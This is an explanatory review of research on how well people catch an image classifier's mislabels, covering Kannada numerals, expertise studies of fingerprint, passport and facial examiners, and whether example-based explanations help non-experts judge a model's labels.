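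The criteria need some caution too, since people may object more readily when 43% of the labels are wrong.

### Were the Kannada images simply harder?

Because the same people judged both sets, differences between people can't explain the gap, but differences between the two sets of images could.

The researchers tried to rule this out using structural similarity, a standard measure of how closely two images resemble each other. They measured how far each numeral and each example was from the average image of its class. The two sets did not differ significantly, but with 21 numerals in each, a real difference could easily go undetected.

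The measure also leaves out how closely a numeral resembles the class that the model wrongly chose, which affects how hard the error is to spot. If the model labels a messy handwritten 6 as a 1, anyone can see the mistake, but if it labels the same image as a 0, some people will hesitate. The image is equally far from the average 6 in both cases. A fair match would also need to account for this resemblance, because some pairs of Kannada numerals may look more alike than the Arabic pairs in the study.

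Prabhu's method of choosing test images gives another reason for doubt. The Kannada 0 is the same as the Arabic 0, and the Kannada 3 and 7 both look rather like an Arabic 2. Prabhu ran a network trained on ordinary MNIST over each volunteer's 0s, 3s and 7s, and scored the volunteers by how often the network classified these digits as 0, 2 and 2 respectively. The eight volunteers with the worst scores supplied all 10,000 test images. Prabhu wanted a harder, more informative test because networks got more than 99% right when the images were divided at random.

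If Ford and Keane took their labels from the test images, as researchers normally do, all their Kannada numerals came from people with unusual handwriting. Even native readers might struggle to read some of them.

At least one of the shapes was also partly familiar to English speakers. Ford and Keane used the Kannada 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the Kannada 7 resembles an Arabic 2. People who have read 2s all their lives could find this shape easier to recognise, or they could accept a variation that is fine in a 2 but wrong in a Kannada 7.

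The images may explain some of the fall in sensitivity, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Participants wrongly objected to correct Kannada labels nearly 30 times as often as to correct MNIST labels, even though these Kannada images were clear enough for the model to classify correctly.

Some evidence also suggests that the result doesn't depend on one small set of images. In their later study, Ford and Keane recruited 98 native English speakers to judge 36 labels that the model had given to Kannada numerals, half of them wrong. They used the numerals 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 because the model often confused them. About half the participants saw the same kind of explanation as in the earlier study.

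| | Earlier study | Later study, same kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of right Kannada labels | 4.26 | 4.35 |
| Mean rating of wrong Kannada labels | 3.15 | 2.83 |

People again struggled much more with wrong labels than with right ones, but this time they leaned slightly towards rejecting the wrong ones. Leaving out neutral ratings, they were right about 76% of the time, compared with about 67% if the earlier results are adjusted to an even mix of right and wrong labels. So whether people tend to see unfamiliar errors as correct, as Ford and Keane claim, probably depends on which errors they see.

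The Kannada 6, which appeared only in the later study, shows how much knowledge it can take to read even a simple numeral. Prabhu found that it has a textbook form and an everyday form that looks like a mirror image of an Arabic 3. Many of the volunteers in Bangalore used one or both. Someone who has seen only the textbook form cannot know that the everyday form is also a 6.

### Everyone saw an explanation

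Ford and Keane conclude that the examples helped people recognise correct Kannada labels but did not help them find wrong ones. Their experiment can't support either conclusion, because every participant saw examples with every label. Without examples, people might have caught 30% of the Kannada errors or 60%. The later study can't show whether examples helped either, because it compared two ways of choosing them and had no group without them.

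*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included people judging unfamiliar material, though it used photographs instead of numerals. Members of the public saw a photograph with a model's label and decided whether the label was right. Some judged a wide range of objects and animals from ImageNet, and others judged dog breeds, which most people know much less about. For each kind of photograph, one group also saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class, while another saw only the label and the model's confidence in it.

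| | No similar images | Three similar images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 72.4% correct | 76.1% correct |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% correct | 57.2% correct |

The drop on dogs was statistically significant. For the ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues report that similar images did significantly better than two kinds of heatmap, but they don't report a significant advantage over no explanation. The results suggest that examples can do harm when people lack expertise.

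The dog results don't show whether the examples made people less able to judge the labels or just more willing to agree with the model. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, partly because the researchers had altered some of the photographs to fool the model. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than the average in either dog group. When most labels are wrong, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will tend to lower their accuracy, even if they can tell correct labels from wrong ones as well as before.

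All participants also saw a short definition and three typical training images of the predicted class before each question. These served much the same purpose as Ford and Keane's chart, so the comparison shows what similar images add for someone who already has a reference. It is therefore a useful guide to what Ford and Keane's missing group might have shown, but the effect could differ because Kannada numerals are much simpler than photographs of dogs.

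### What would a test with Kannada readers add?

The best way to tell whether people struggle because the images are difficult or because they cannot read them is to show the same images to people who can. Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2019) did this with letters in *Reading Increases the Compositionality of Visual Word Representations*. They recruited 19 readers of Telugu and 20 readers of Malayalam, two Indian languages with different scripts. All were students at the same institute, and none could read both languages.

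Each trial showed 16 letters, 15 of them identical, and participants had to say which half of the screen contained the odd one out. One group could read Telugu and the other Malayalam, and everyone did the task in both scripts. Readers of each script were faster than non-readers. An easier script or a quicker group can't explain this, because neither would have given both groups an advantage in the script they could read. Agrawal and colleagues also measured how quickly people responded to a plain circle, to check their general speed.

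Pairs of letters that non-readers found hard to tell apart were still usually hard for readers, with correlations of about 0.9 in both scripts. If the same is true of numerals, a set of Kannada errors that happened to be between similar-looking pairs would be difficult for everybody, and researchers who tested only English speakers would wrongly attribute the difficulty to the participants' lack of expertise.

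No published classifier debugging test appears to have used Kannada readers. Both of Ford and Keane's Kannada studies recruited native English speakers. A 2024 University College Dublin doctoral thesis, *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also used MNIST and Kannada-MNIST to study people with different levels of expertise, but its abstract does not mention Kannada readers.

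Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since Prabhu found 65 daily users of the numerals in one city. It couldn't fully copy the Telugu and Malayalam design, because people who read Kannada numerals nearly always read Arabic ones too. One group would be fluent in both sets and the other in only Arabic ones, which is still enough to estimate how much reading contributes.

If Kannada readers judged Ford and Keane's 42 labels and had a d′ of 3.4 for both MNIST and Kannada, the English speakers' entire loss of 2.3 would be due to their inability to read the numerals. If the Kannada readers instead had a d′ of 3.4 for MNIST and 2.4 for Kannada, the images would account for about 1.0 of the loss and reading for the other 1.3. Half of each group could judge the labels without examples, which would show whether the examples help or mislead people who can't read the numerals.

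## Where does the skill come from, and do years on the job supply it?

People seem to learn to spot errors through long practice with one kind of material, but years in a job don't guarantee the skill. Fingerprint examiners are much better than novices at telling similar prints apart. Australian passport officers compare faces daily but did no better than untrained people in tests. Both jobs involve checking software output, because the prints and faces often come from a computer search of a large database.

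### Knowing how far a shape can vary

English speakers had a chart of the Kannada numerals but still missed many of the classifier's errors. Ford and Keane think this was because the English speakers didn't know how far each numeral's shape could vary.

Knowing a numeral's printed form isn't enough to judge handwritten versions of it. Suppose an invented numeral is printed as an upright, closed loop. People writing it by hand typically lean it about 10 degrees and leave a gap of about half a millimetre in the loop. One handwritten version leans 20 degrees but is fully closed, and another is upright with a gap of 2 millimetres. A fluent reader has seen plenty of loops that lean twice as far as usual but hardly any with four times the usual gap, so the open loop looks wrong. Someone who has seen only the printed form may think the leaning one looks worse, because the whole shape is tilted.

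The reader also has to know the other numerals. An open loop doesn't matter if no other numeral in the script looks like one, but if another does, the gap may distinguish the two. A chart can therefore help people a lot in recognizing correct labels, since most correctly labelled numerals look roughly like the ideal. It helps less with errors, because a mislabelled numeral can look roughly like the ideal too.

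### Chess players see groups of pieces

Ford and Keane think experts may learn the range of a class through chunking, which means storing several pieces of information as one familiar unit. Chase and Simon (1973) used this idea in *Perception in Chess* to explain why chess masters remember positions so well.

Researchers tested a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. With positions from real games that had about 25 pieces left, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers shuffled the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

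Chase and Simon reasoned that if a master can remember 20 or more pieces but has room for only about five items in short-term memory, each item must be a group of four or five pieces. A king sheltered by a rook and three pawns, for example, might count as one item. The master didn't simply have a better memory, and didn't depend on remembering famous games either. In an extra test with nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master recalled 83% of the pieces in the four positions he recognised and 79% in the other five.

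A single master is weak evidence, and later research has corrected part of the result. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples of chess players, musicians, programmers and others, 903 people in all. Experts kept a moderate advantage even when the material was shuffled. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for small effects that may have gone unpublished. Chunking predicts a small advantage because shuffling leaves a few familiar groups intact by chance.

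For numerals, a chunk might be a loop joined to a stem, which a fluent reader sees as a 6 without inspecting the parts. But the chess players only had to remember positions, not find mistakes.

### Fingerprint examiners are good at rejecting near misses

Comparing fingerprints is closer to debugging a classifier. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print, or with a candidate from a database search, and decides whether the same finger left both. The search software may return a print that looks very similar but belongs to someone else, and the examiner has to reject it.

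*The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching* (Thompson and Tangen, 2014) reports four experiments with qualified examiners, who averaged about 14 years' experience, and undergraduates with none.

| Test | Examiners correct | Novices correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of prints covered in visual noise | 87.2% | 71.9% |
| Two prints shown five seconds apart | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Prints to recognise after five minutes | 54.2% | 52.4% |
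| Pairs shown for either 2 or 60 seconds | 86.7% | 64.3% |

To set the amount of noise in the noise test, the researchers asked three qualified examiners when a print no longer had enough detail for an identification. The noise hid the ridge endings and forks that examiners learn to look for, but the examiners who took the test still got 87% right. Thompson and Tangen conclude that much of the skill is fast recognition based on prints the examiner has seen before, and that deliberately checking each detail matters less than examiners tell the courts.

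Most examiners said they wouldn't be able to match prints accurately after seeing them for two seconds, but they did far better than the novices. Having a full minute to analyze the prints raised the examiners' accuracy by 19.5% and the novices' by only 6.8%.

The examiners' main strength was in rejecting similar prints from different people. The test with a five-second gap shows this most clearly.

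| | Examiners correct | Novices correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 54% | 62% |
| Different fingers, similar prints | 82% | 46% |

The formulas for sensitivity and the criterion also work here if a pair of prints from different fingers counts as the signal, like a wrong label. The examiners' d′ is about 1.0 and the novices' about 0.2. The criterion is −0.40 for the examiners and 0.20 for the novices, so the examiners were better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones and readier to say that two prints differed. These values are rough because they come from group averages. The novices judged more than half of the pairs from different people to match, much as English speakers accepted more than half of the wrong Kannada labels.

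More surprisingly, when the examiners took a memory test five minutes after studying 50 prints, they were barely better than chance at recognising new impressions of the same fingers. Chess masters, by contrast, remember positions. The difference may be that an examiner normally has both prints in view. The result complicates the theory that examiners judge new prints by their resemblance to old ones, which requires some trace of the old prints to survive in memory. Thompson and Tangen admit that nobody knows how examiners store that trace.

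### How far does the skill extend?

If fingerprint examiners were simply good at seeing detail, they should also be good at comparing other things. Searston and Tangen (2017) tested this in *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*. They used upside-down faces, which vary naturally, as fingerprints do, but hardly anyone has practised comparing them.

Sixteen examiners and 16 undergraduates searched screens of 40 fingerprints for the odd one out, such as a loop among 39 whorls. They also searched screens of 40 upside-down faces for the one woman among 39 men, or the reverse.

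| | Examiners | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Odd print found | 92% | 32% |
| Odd face found | 74% | 61% |
| Seconds per screen of prints | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| Seconds per screen of faces | 21.7 | 11.1 |

The examiners' advantage fell from 60 percentage points on prints to 13 on faces, and the 13-point difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.075). The study had so few participants that this result is only weak evidence that the advantage disappeared. But the examiners spent almost twice as long as the novices on the faces, so patience may explain any remaining advantage.

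A second experiment removed the difference in time by showing another 32 people each pair of images for 0.4 seconds. Searston and Tangen scored them on A′, a measure similar to d′ on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Examiners scored 0.78 on prints against the novices' 0.72, and 0.59 on faces against 0.57. The examiners' advantage was again larger on prints than on faces, but not significantly so. Both groups were so close to guessing on faces that a real difference would have been hard to see. People who did well with prints tended to do well with faces too (a correlation of 0.50), so some of the skill may be general.

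Scrambling fingerprints is a cleaner test because it keeps the material and destroys only its structure, as shuffling the pieces does to a chess position. In *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (2021), examiners were better than novices at finding differences between intact prints, but not between scrambled ones. Together, these experiments are good evidence that expertise loses most of its value outside the material people have practised on, but they don't show that it always loses all of it.

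Experience might even do harm on problems that look like an expert's own field but work differently. Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that experts do worse than novices on such problems, because the familiar appearance gives experts their usual confidence, while novices know to be careful. Mars's main example is the physicists and mathematicians who built financial models before the 2008 crisis. On this account, the danger should be greatest when the two fields share a vocabulary, when someone wants an immediate answer, and when feedback comes late.

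This is a theory without new data. Even the financial example doesn't show novices doing better on the same problems, which is the comparison needed to support the theory. The fingerprint examiners don't fit the theory, because they slowed down when they saw faces and did at least as well as the novices. But an upside-down face looks nothing like a fingerprint, so the examiners were unlikely to confuse the two.

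Numerals would be a better test. An English speaker might confidently reject a correctly labelled Kannada 7 because it looks like an Arabic 2, while a person who reads neither script would hesitate. Ford and Keane's participants seemed to know that they were unfamiliar with Kannada, since they gave its labels less extreme ratings. However, the published averages don't separate the look-alike numerals from the others.

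### Years of comparing faces did not help passport officers

Fingerprint examiners in Australian police departments train for at least five years, so their skill could come from the training or from the work that follows. Passport officers are a useful comparison because they get a lot of practice but little training.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers at the Sydney Passport Office who had been in the job for more than eight years on average. In one test, students carrying identity cards approached the desks of 30 officers, who each had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the photographs of someone else.

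Real impostors would probably have gone undetected more often. The valid photographs were only a few days old, while passport photographs can be several years old. The researchers also had to find each student's "impostor" among 17 people of the same sex, and a criminal could search much harder for someone with a similar face.

That test had no comparison group, but two others did. In one, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs. The officers took much longer and were no more accurate overall, although they were slightly better at matching new photographs to official identity documents. In the other, 30 officers got 79.2% right on a standard face-matching test, on which 194 people from the general population had averaged 81.3%.

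White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, then studied a task in which people check a computer's suggestions. When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares the new photograph with existing passport photographs and returns a "candidate list" of the most similar faces. If the applicant already has a passport under another name, the photograph from that passport should be on the list, and an officer has to notice it.

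In the experiment, each person saw an applicant's photograph above a list of eight candidates from a database of more than a million. They judged 180 of these lists and had 18 seconds for each one to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there. On half the lists, the researchers had replaced the lowest-ranked candidate with an older photograph of the applicant.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
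|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |

The facial examiners were specialists who investigate suspected fraud. The passport officers used the same software at work, checking an average of about 60 lists a day, but had received only limited training. The passport officers' result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the untrained students and members of the public.

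Experienced staff were wrong on more than half of the lists. The applicant was missing from half of all the lists, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers did. But that strategy would have caught no fraud, so the officers' work still had some value. Answering "not there" half the time and otherwise picking a face at random would have scored only about 28%.

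The two papers show no sign that a decade of daily practice greatly improves officers' accuracy. They report five correlations between years of employment and accuracy, for different tests and groups. Three were slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.25, and the other two were practically zero. The groups were small, and some officers took more than one of the tests in 2014, so experience may still bring a modest benefit. Among the 24 officers in 2015, for example, a correlation had to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant.

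People also varied widely around these averages. In the 2015 study, individual passport staff got from 20% to 85% of the lists right.

The most likely reason the officers didn't improve is that they rarely found out when they were wrong, as White and colleagues suggested in 2014. An officer who lets an impostor through may never hear about it. People get more feedback when they read digits. A teacher corrects a child who misreads a 6, and an adult who misreads a phone number soon finds out when a stranger answers. This may be why nearly everyone becomes an expert at reading digits, while people can compare strangers' faces for years without improving.

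Feedback can't fully explain the fingerprint examiners' skill, though. Real cases seldom come with a definite answer, so if examiners learned from feedback, they probably got much of it in training. Thompson and Tangen recommend training on many varied pairs with immediate correction, which they think could produce experts faster than formal rules do, but they didn't test such a programme.

### Why were the facial examiners better?

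The seven facial examiners beat the passport officers by 21 percentage points. In such a small group, one or two exceptional people could change the average a lot. The published statistics imply a plausible range of about 7 to 35 points for the true gap, so the examiners were almost certainly better, but how much better is uncertain.

When the applicant was on the list, a person could err by choosing the wrong face (a misidentification) or by saying that the applicant wasn't there (a miss). Examiners made 20% fewer misidentifications than the other groups but about the same number of misses. They were also right more often when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues suggest that the examiners' expertise lies in seeing differences between faces, just as fingerprint examiners are best at rejecting similar prints from different people.

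This skill is impressive, but a miss is the mistake that lets a fraudulent application through. An officer who picks the wrong face has at least raised an alarm, so someone may look at the application again. In the Australian system, the examiners, who were the most skilled, investigated only the cases that ordinary officers had flagged, so they never saw the ones the officers had missed.

The experiment can't show why the examiners did better. The passport office had no formal test for choosing them, but people who were good with faces may have been more likely to stay in the role. The examiners also received more training than the officers and spent more of each day on detailed comparisons. They worked with other specialists, discussed cases and got feedback. Earlier studies found that feedback and working in groups can both improve face matching, although the gains from feedback were modest.

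At least some of the training agencies provide seems not to work. Nearly all the officers in the 2014 study had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces part by part, but they did no better than people who had never taken it.

Natural ability can produce the same accuracy without the examiners' training. Super-recognisers have an exceptional talent for faces, which researchers identify through tests. In *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023), those who met a looser standard got 65.4% right on a candidate-list test, and those who met a stricter one got 73.4%. Both groups easily beat the ordinary participants, and neither differed significantly from facial examiners. Judging by the statistics, the examiner group was again very small, so the comparison with examiners could have missed a real difference.

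This shows that an employer could get good results by selecting people, but not that the examiners' skill came from selection. Other evidence suggests that talent alone doesn't explain their skill. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) compared super-recognisers with forensic examiners in a laboratory study and an international test involving 27 forensic departments in 14 countries. The two groups were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Super-recognisers were fast, tended to answer "same person" and were sometimes extremely confident when they misidentified someone. Examiners were slow, had no such tendency and avoided misidentifications.

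The two groups should have behaved more alike if examiners were simply super-recognisers who had gone into this work, so training probably gave the examiners a different method, or at least made them more cautious about naming the wrong person. Caution alone would produce more misses as well as fewer misidentifications, but the seven examiners in the 2015 study didn't miss more faces than anyone else, so they must have been better at telling the faces apart.

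### Better software makes the human task harder

The software in the 2015 study was good for its time. In a benchmark with 1.6 million police photographs, it placed the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. Modern systems use deep neural networks, and in the 2023 comparison they were as accurate as the human experts.

An employee whose skill stays the same could make more mistakes after a software upgrade, because better software can find closer lookalikes. A search of a huge database finds strangers who look very much like the applicant, and White and colleagues think this is one reason their participants did worse than people in older studies, where researchers had picked the faces by hand from small collections. *Beyond minutiae* (2025) describes the same problem with fingerprints, where improved algorithms return increasingly similar prints.

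The 69%, 48% and 48% figures come from one task with one generation of software, so today's officers might do better or worse. The finding that practice alone didn't help is more likely to still hold, because it also appeared in the 2014 tests, in which people compared faces without search software.

The human experts and the neural networks in the 2023 study also disagreed about which faces looked similar. Combining their scores was the most promising way to increase accuracy, which suggests that a skilled person can still help when the software is equally good.

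### Measuring the skill directly

If length of service predicts skill so poorly, employers need another way to find good checkers. White and colleagues recommend testing staff on simulations of their work that use cases with known answers. They argue that some people are consistently much better than others, so choosing the better ones should help immediately and cost little. In the 2014 tests, some officers made no mistakes, while others got fewer than 70% right on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

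An employer could also slip known matches into ordinary work to see how people perform when real matches are rare. The researchers put a match on half of their lists, but by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Telling staff which matches they had missed could also give them the feedback that their work normally lacks.

Researchers could assume that participants in the digit studies were experts, but they can't assume this for most other classifiers. If they recruit "experts" by job title or years of service, they may end up with people who are no better at the task than novices, and wrongly conclude that expertise doesn't help.

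## Can explanations stand in for expertise?

So far, explanations have made up for only a small part of the expertise people lack. In an experiment with Kannada numerals, people who couldn't read the script judged a classifier's labels slightly better when each label came with typical examples of the numeral. In an experiment on identifying birds, people who knew few species mostly adopted the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

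A good substitute for expertise would be valuable because expert checkers can be scarce, and years in a job don't reliably produce them. In principle, an explanation could give novices knowledge they lack, such as how much a handwritten numeral can vary before it becomes a different one.

### Similar images can make a wrong label look right

Showing people similar training images tends to make a model's mistakes more convincing. When a model labels a 6 as a 0, for example, the explanation shows three 0s that look rather like 6s. These images barely influence fluent readers of the numerals, but people who can't read the numerals have little else to judge by.

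The same thing can happen with photographs. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that people found hardest to judge when a classifier's label came with an explanation. In one case, a classifier that works by finding similar images labelled a California gull "western gull", and twenty-one people failed to reject the label. The list covers only birds for which fewer than a quarter of the judgements were right, so it doesn't show how often people go wrong in general. But two species of gull can look so alike that a few photographs of the wrong one would reassure almost anyone who isn't a birdwatcher.

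### Choosing typical examples instead

Ford and Keane designed Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection to make such mistakes easier to see. It still shows three training images from the class the model chose, but it picks typical members of that class. If the model labels a 6 as a 0, three neat 0s should make the mismatch obvious, while three squashed 0s with tails could hide it.

The software has to work out what "typical" means for each class, and which parts of the image matter. It does this in six steps:

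1. A technique called LIME finds the patches of each training image that most affect the model's label. It alters different combinations of patches, 500 times per image, and tracks how the model's answer changes.
2. The software gathers these patches from 1,000 images of each class and keeps the ones that turn up often or in much the same place.
3. A second technique, SAGE, blanks out each remaining patch in many images of the class and measures the change in the model's confidence. The software drops patches that make little difference.
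4. The software sorts the rest into seven groups by shape, keeps the patch with the best SAGE score from each group, and removes any that largely overlap. Each surviving patch becomes a "mask", which marks the pixels to compare.
5. It builds a prototype of the class by taking the median brightness of each pixel across all the training images in that class.
6. It ranks training images from the predicted class by how much they differ from the prototype inside the masks, and shows the three that differ least.

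The ranking uses this formula:

loss = ρ × Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N is a training image that the software might show, P is the prototype and Mᵢ is one of the masks. The software subtracts the prototype from the image pixel by pixel. It multiplies each difference by 1 inside the mask and by 0 outside it (the ⊙ symbol), squares the results and adds them up. It repeats this for every mask and adds the totals (the Σ symbol). Ford and Keane set ρ, a constant that scales the result, to 1.

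In an invented example, each image has only three pixels, and a single mask covers the first two. The model has put the new image in the wrong class, and the software must pick one of two training images from that class.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Distance from new image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Prototype | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Training image A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
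| Training image B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A search for similar images would pick A, which looks almost the same as the new image and so makes the wrong label seem reasonable. (The older method compares each feature's contribution to the label, but this example compares pixels for simplicity.) The new method picks B because B nearly matches the prototype in the two pixels inside the mask. B's third pixel is far from the prototype's, but it has no effect because it is outside the mask.

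Ford and Keane tested the method on 50 correctly labelled and 50 incorrectly labelled Kannada numerals. Its examples were about 25% closer to the class prototype than the older method's, and about 40% further from the new image. This confirms that the software works as intended, but the result was almost guaranteed because the method ranks images by closeness to a prototype. A user study would be needed to find out whether such examples help people.

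### How much did the typical examples help?

In Ford and Keane's later Kannada study, 98 English speakers judged 36 labels, half of them wrong. One group saw the most similar training images and the other saw typical ones.

| | Similar images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Mean rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
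| Mistaken judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per label | 15.68 | 12.93 |

The remaining judgements were presumably neutral. Of the 36 labels, a typical person in the second group judged about 25 correctly, compared with 23 in the first.

The gain is statistically significant but modest compared with how much individual scores varied. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw typical images would score higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the examples made no difference. The 62% figure assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve.

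Comparison with fluent readers is a more demanding test. In the original Kannada study, people rated right labels for ordinary digits 2.65 points higher than wrong ones. In the later study, the gap for Kannada numerals was 1.52 points with similar images and 1.84 with typical ones. By this measure, switching from similar to typical images moved people a little over a quarter of the way to the fluent readers' result. The comparison is rough because the images and error rates differed, but it suggests that people still lacked most of what a fluent reader knows.

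The improvement does seem to be in people's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. If typical images had made people more suspicious of all labels, ratings of right labels should have fallen too, and at 4.35 they had plenty of room to fall. Differences in image difficulty can't explain the result either, because both groups judged the same images. But Ford and Keane don't report separate rates for errors caught and false alarms, which would be a better test.

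People who saw typical images were also almost three seconds faster per label, but they didn't find the explanations more helpful. For wrong labels, their average helpfulness rating was 3.11, compared with 3.27 in the other group, and the difference wasn't significant. An employer who asked staff which explanations they preferred could easily pick the worse ones.

Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, which is reasonable, since both judged the same model and half the labels they saw were wrong. Ford and Keane point out that this may be an advantage, because people made better judgements without coming to trust a system they didn't fully understand.

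### Are typical images an explanation or just a better chart?

The ranking formula doesn't include the new image. So if the software ranks every training image in a class, it will show the same three pictures of a 4 with each numeral that the model labels 4. Ford and Keane describe the ranking this way at one point, but elsewhere they say it reorders candidates that the older method has found. In that case, the new image would affect which candidates are available.

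Either way, the pictures mainly show what a class normally looks like, and little about why the model put this particular image in it. Knowing what the class looks like may be more useful for finding errors, because a person who has learned what a 4 looks like can reject an image wrongly classified as a 4 without knowing anything about the model.

So a much simpler method might work just as well. The software could show the three training images closest to the average 4, with no analysis of which patches affect the model. If people did equally well with those, LIME and SAGE would be unnecessary, which would save a lot of computing time. Ford and Keane didn't test this.

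Typical examples could also mislead people when a class has more than one normal form, as the Kannada 6 does. A median across both forms might resemble only the more common one, or neither. If all three examples showed the same form, a novice could reject a valid 6 written the other way. The average rating of correct labels hardly changed, so this can't have happened often, but the average may hide a problem with one numeral.

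Ford and Keane acknowledge that they tested the method on a single collection of clean, centred images. A pixel-by-pixel median works for numerals because their strokes fall in roughly the same places. The median of a thousand photographs of dogs in different poses would be a blur. Researchers would then need another way to define a typical dog, and the method's effect on people could be quite different.

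### The same explanation can affect experts and novices differently

Typical examples are meant to give novices some of the knowledge they lack, but many explanations rely on people already having it. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) argues that experts benefit from an explanation because they can compare it with their own knowledge of the field, as doctors could with a medical classifier's explanation.

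*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) reports an online chess experiment in which software gave people advice. People with more expertise trusted the software less. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for people with little expertise.

Lower trust isn't the same as better error detection, though. A strong chess player who distrusts all advice will reject good advice along with bad. Experts aren't always more critical, either. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, describe a manufacturing study in which practitioners with more expertise were more accepting of explanations. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a person can find an explanation acceptable and still doubt the advice.

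Comparing experts with novices also leaves some doubt about whether expertise causes the differences between them, because the groups may differ in age, confidence or interest in the task. Dikmen and Burns avoided this problem in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022) by recruiting only non-experts and giving some of them knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as important. The participants used a simulator to invest in loans, with advice from an AI assistant.

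Participants given the experts' knowledge trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong. This is good evidence that knowledge of the subject can itself protect people from bad advice, and that some of it can be passed on in writing. But these participants didn't invest better overall. They may have also rejected some good advice, or replaced a bad loan with another that was just as bad. Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, however, reports that adding experts' knowledge to explanations can improve performance.

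### Birdwatchers and misleading photographs

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed comparison of experts and non-experts. Its 136 participants came largely from birding and conservation groups and an online research platform. A six-bird quiz divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

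Each person then saw 12 photographs. For each one, they named the species, looked at the model's answer and an explanation, and answered again. Some people got three similar training photographs as the explanation, and others got a sentence describing the bird's features. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

They also varied whether the explanation matched the model's answer. If the model misclassified another bird as a yellow-breasted chat, three photographs of chats counted as a "correct" explanation because they matched the model's answer, while three photographs of a different species counted as incorrect. Half of each person's explanations matched.

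| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, similar photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Experts, written descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Non-experts, similar photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Non-experts, written descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The figures for people working alone come from subtracting the gains that Morrison and colleagues report. Non-experts improved a lot with the model's answers but showed little ability to filter out the bad ones. They scored slightly below 50%, the score they would have got by copying the model every time. Experts did better than both the model and their own first answers. The experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed for either group, because nobody saw the model's answers without them.

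Non-experts were especially likely to copy the model when the photographs matched its label. Their accuracy was then 49.3%, almost exactly what they would have scored by always copying it. When the photographs didn't match, their accuracy fell to 36.7% because they more often rejected correct labels. A mismatch is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but suspicion doesn't help much if people can't tell whether the label or the explanation is wrong.

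Experts made better use of the mismatches. When an expert's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the model's label, but only 29% of the time if they did. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its statistics agree with these figures.) So a wrong label with three matching photographs often persuaded experts to give up a correct answer.

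The 57% probably overstates how well experts can spot a bad explanation. In about 60% of the cases where both the label and the explanation were wrong, the photographs showed the bird's true species. For example, the model labelled a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler but showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already answered "Tennessee warbler" only had to notice that the photographs confirmed it. Written descriptions, which couldn't reveal the true species so directly, made no significant difference to how often experts kept their correct answers.

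When non-experts' first answers were right and the classifier's label was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between matching and mismatched explanations. This is weak evidence either way, because non-experts' first answers were seldom right. At 8.3% accuracy, the 25 non-experts who saw photographs would together have given only about a dozen correct first answers in cases where the label was wrong.

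The "experts" were also much less skilled at identifying birds than fluent readers are at recognizing digits, since they named fewer than half of the birds correctly without help. A person who is only fairly sure of a warbler has good reason to reconsider after seeing three similar birds, and a professional ornithologist might have been less likely to change their answer.

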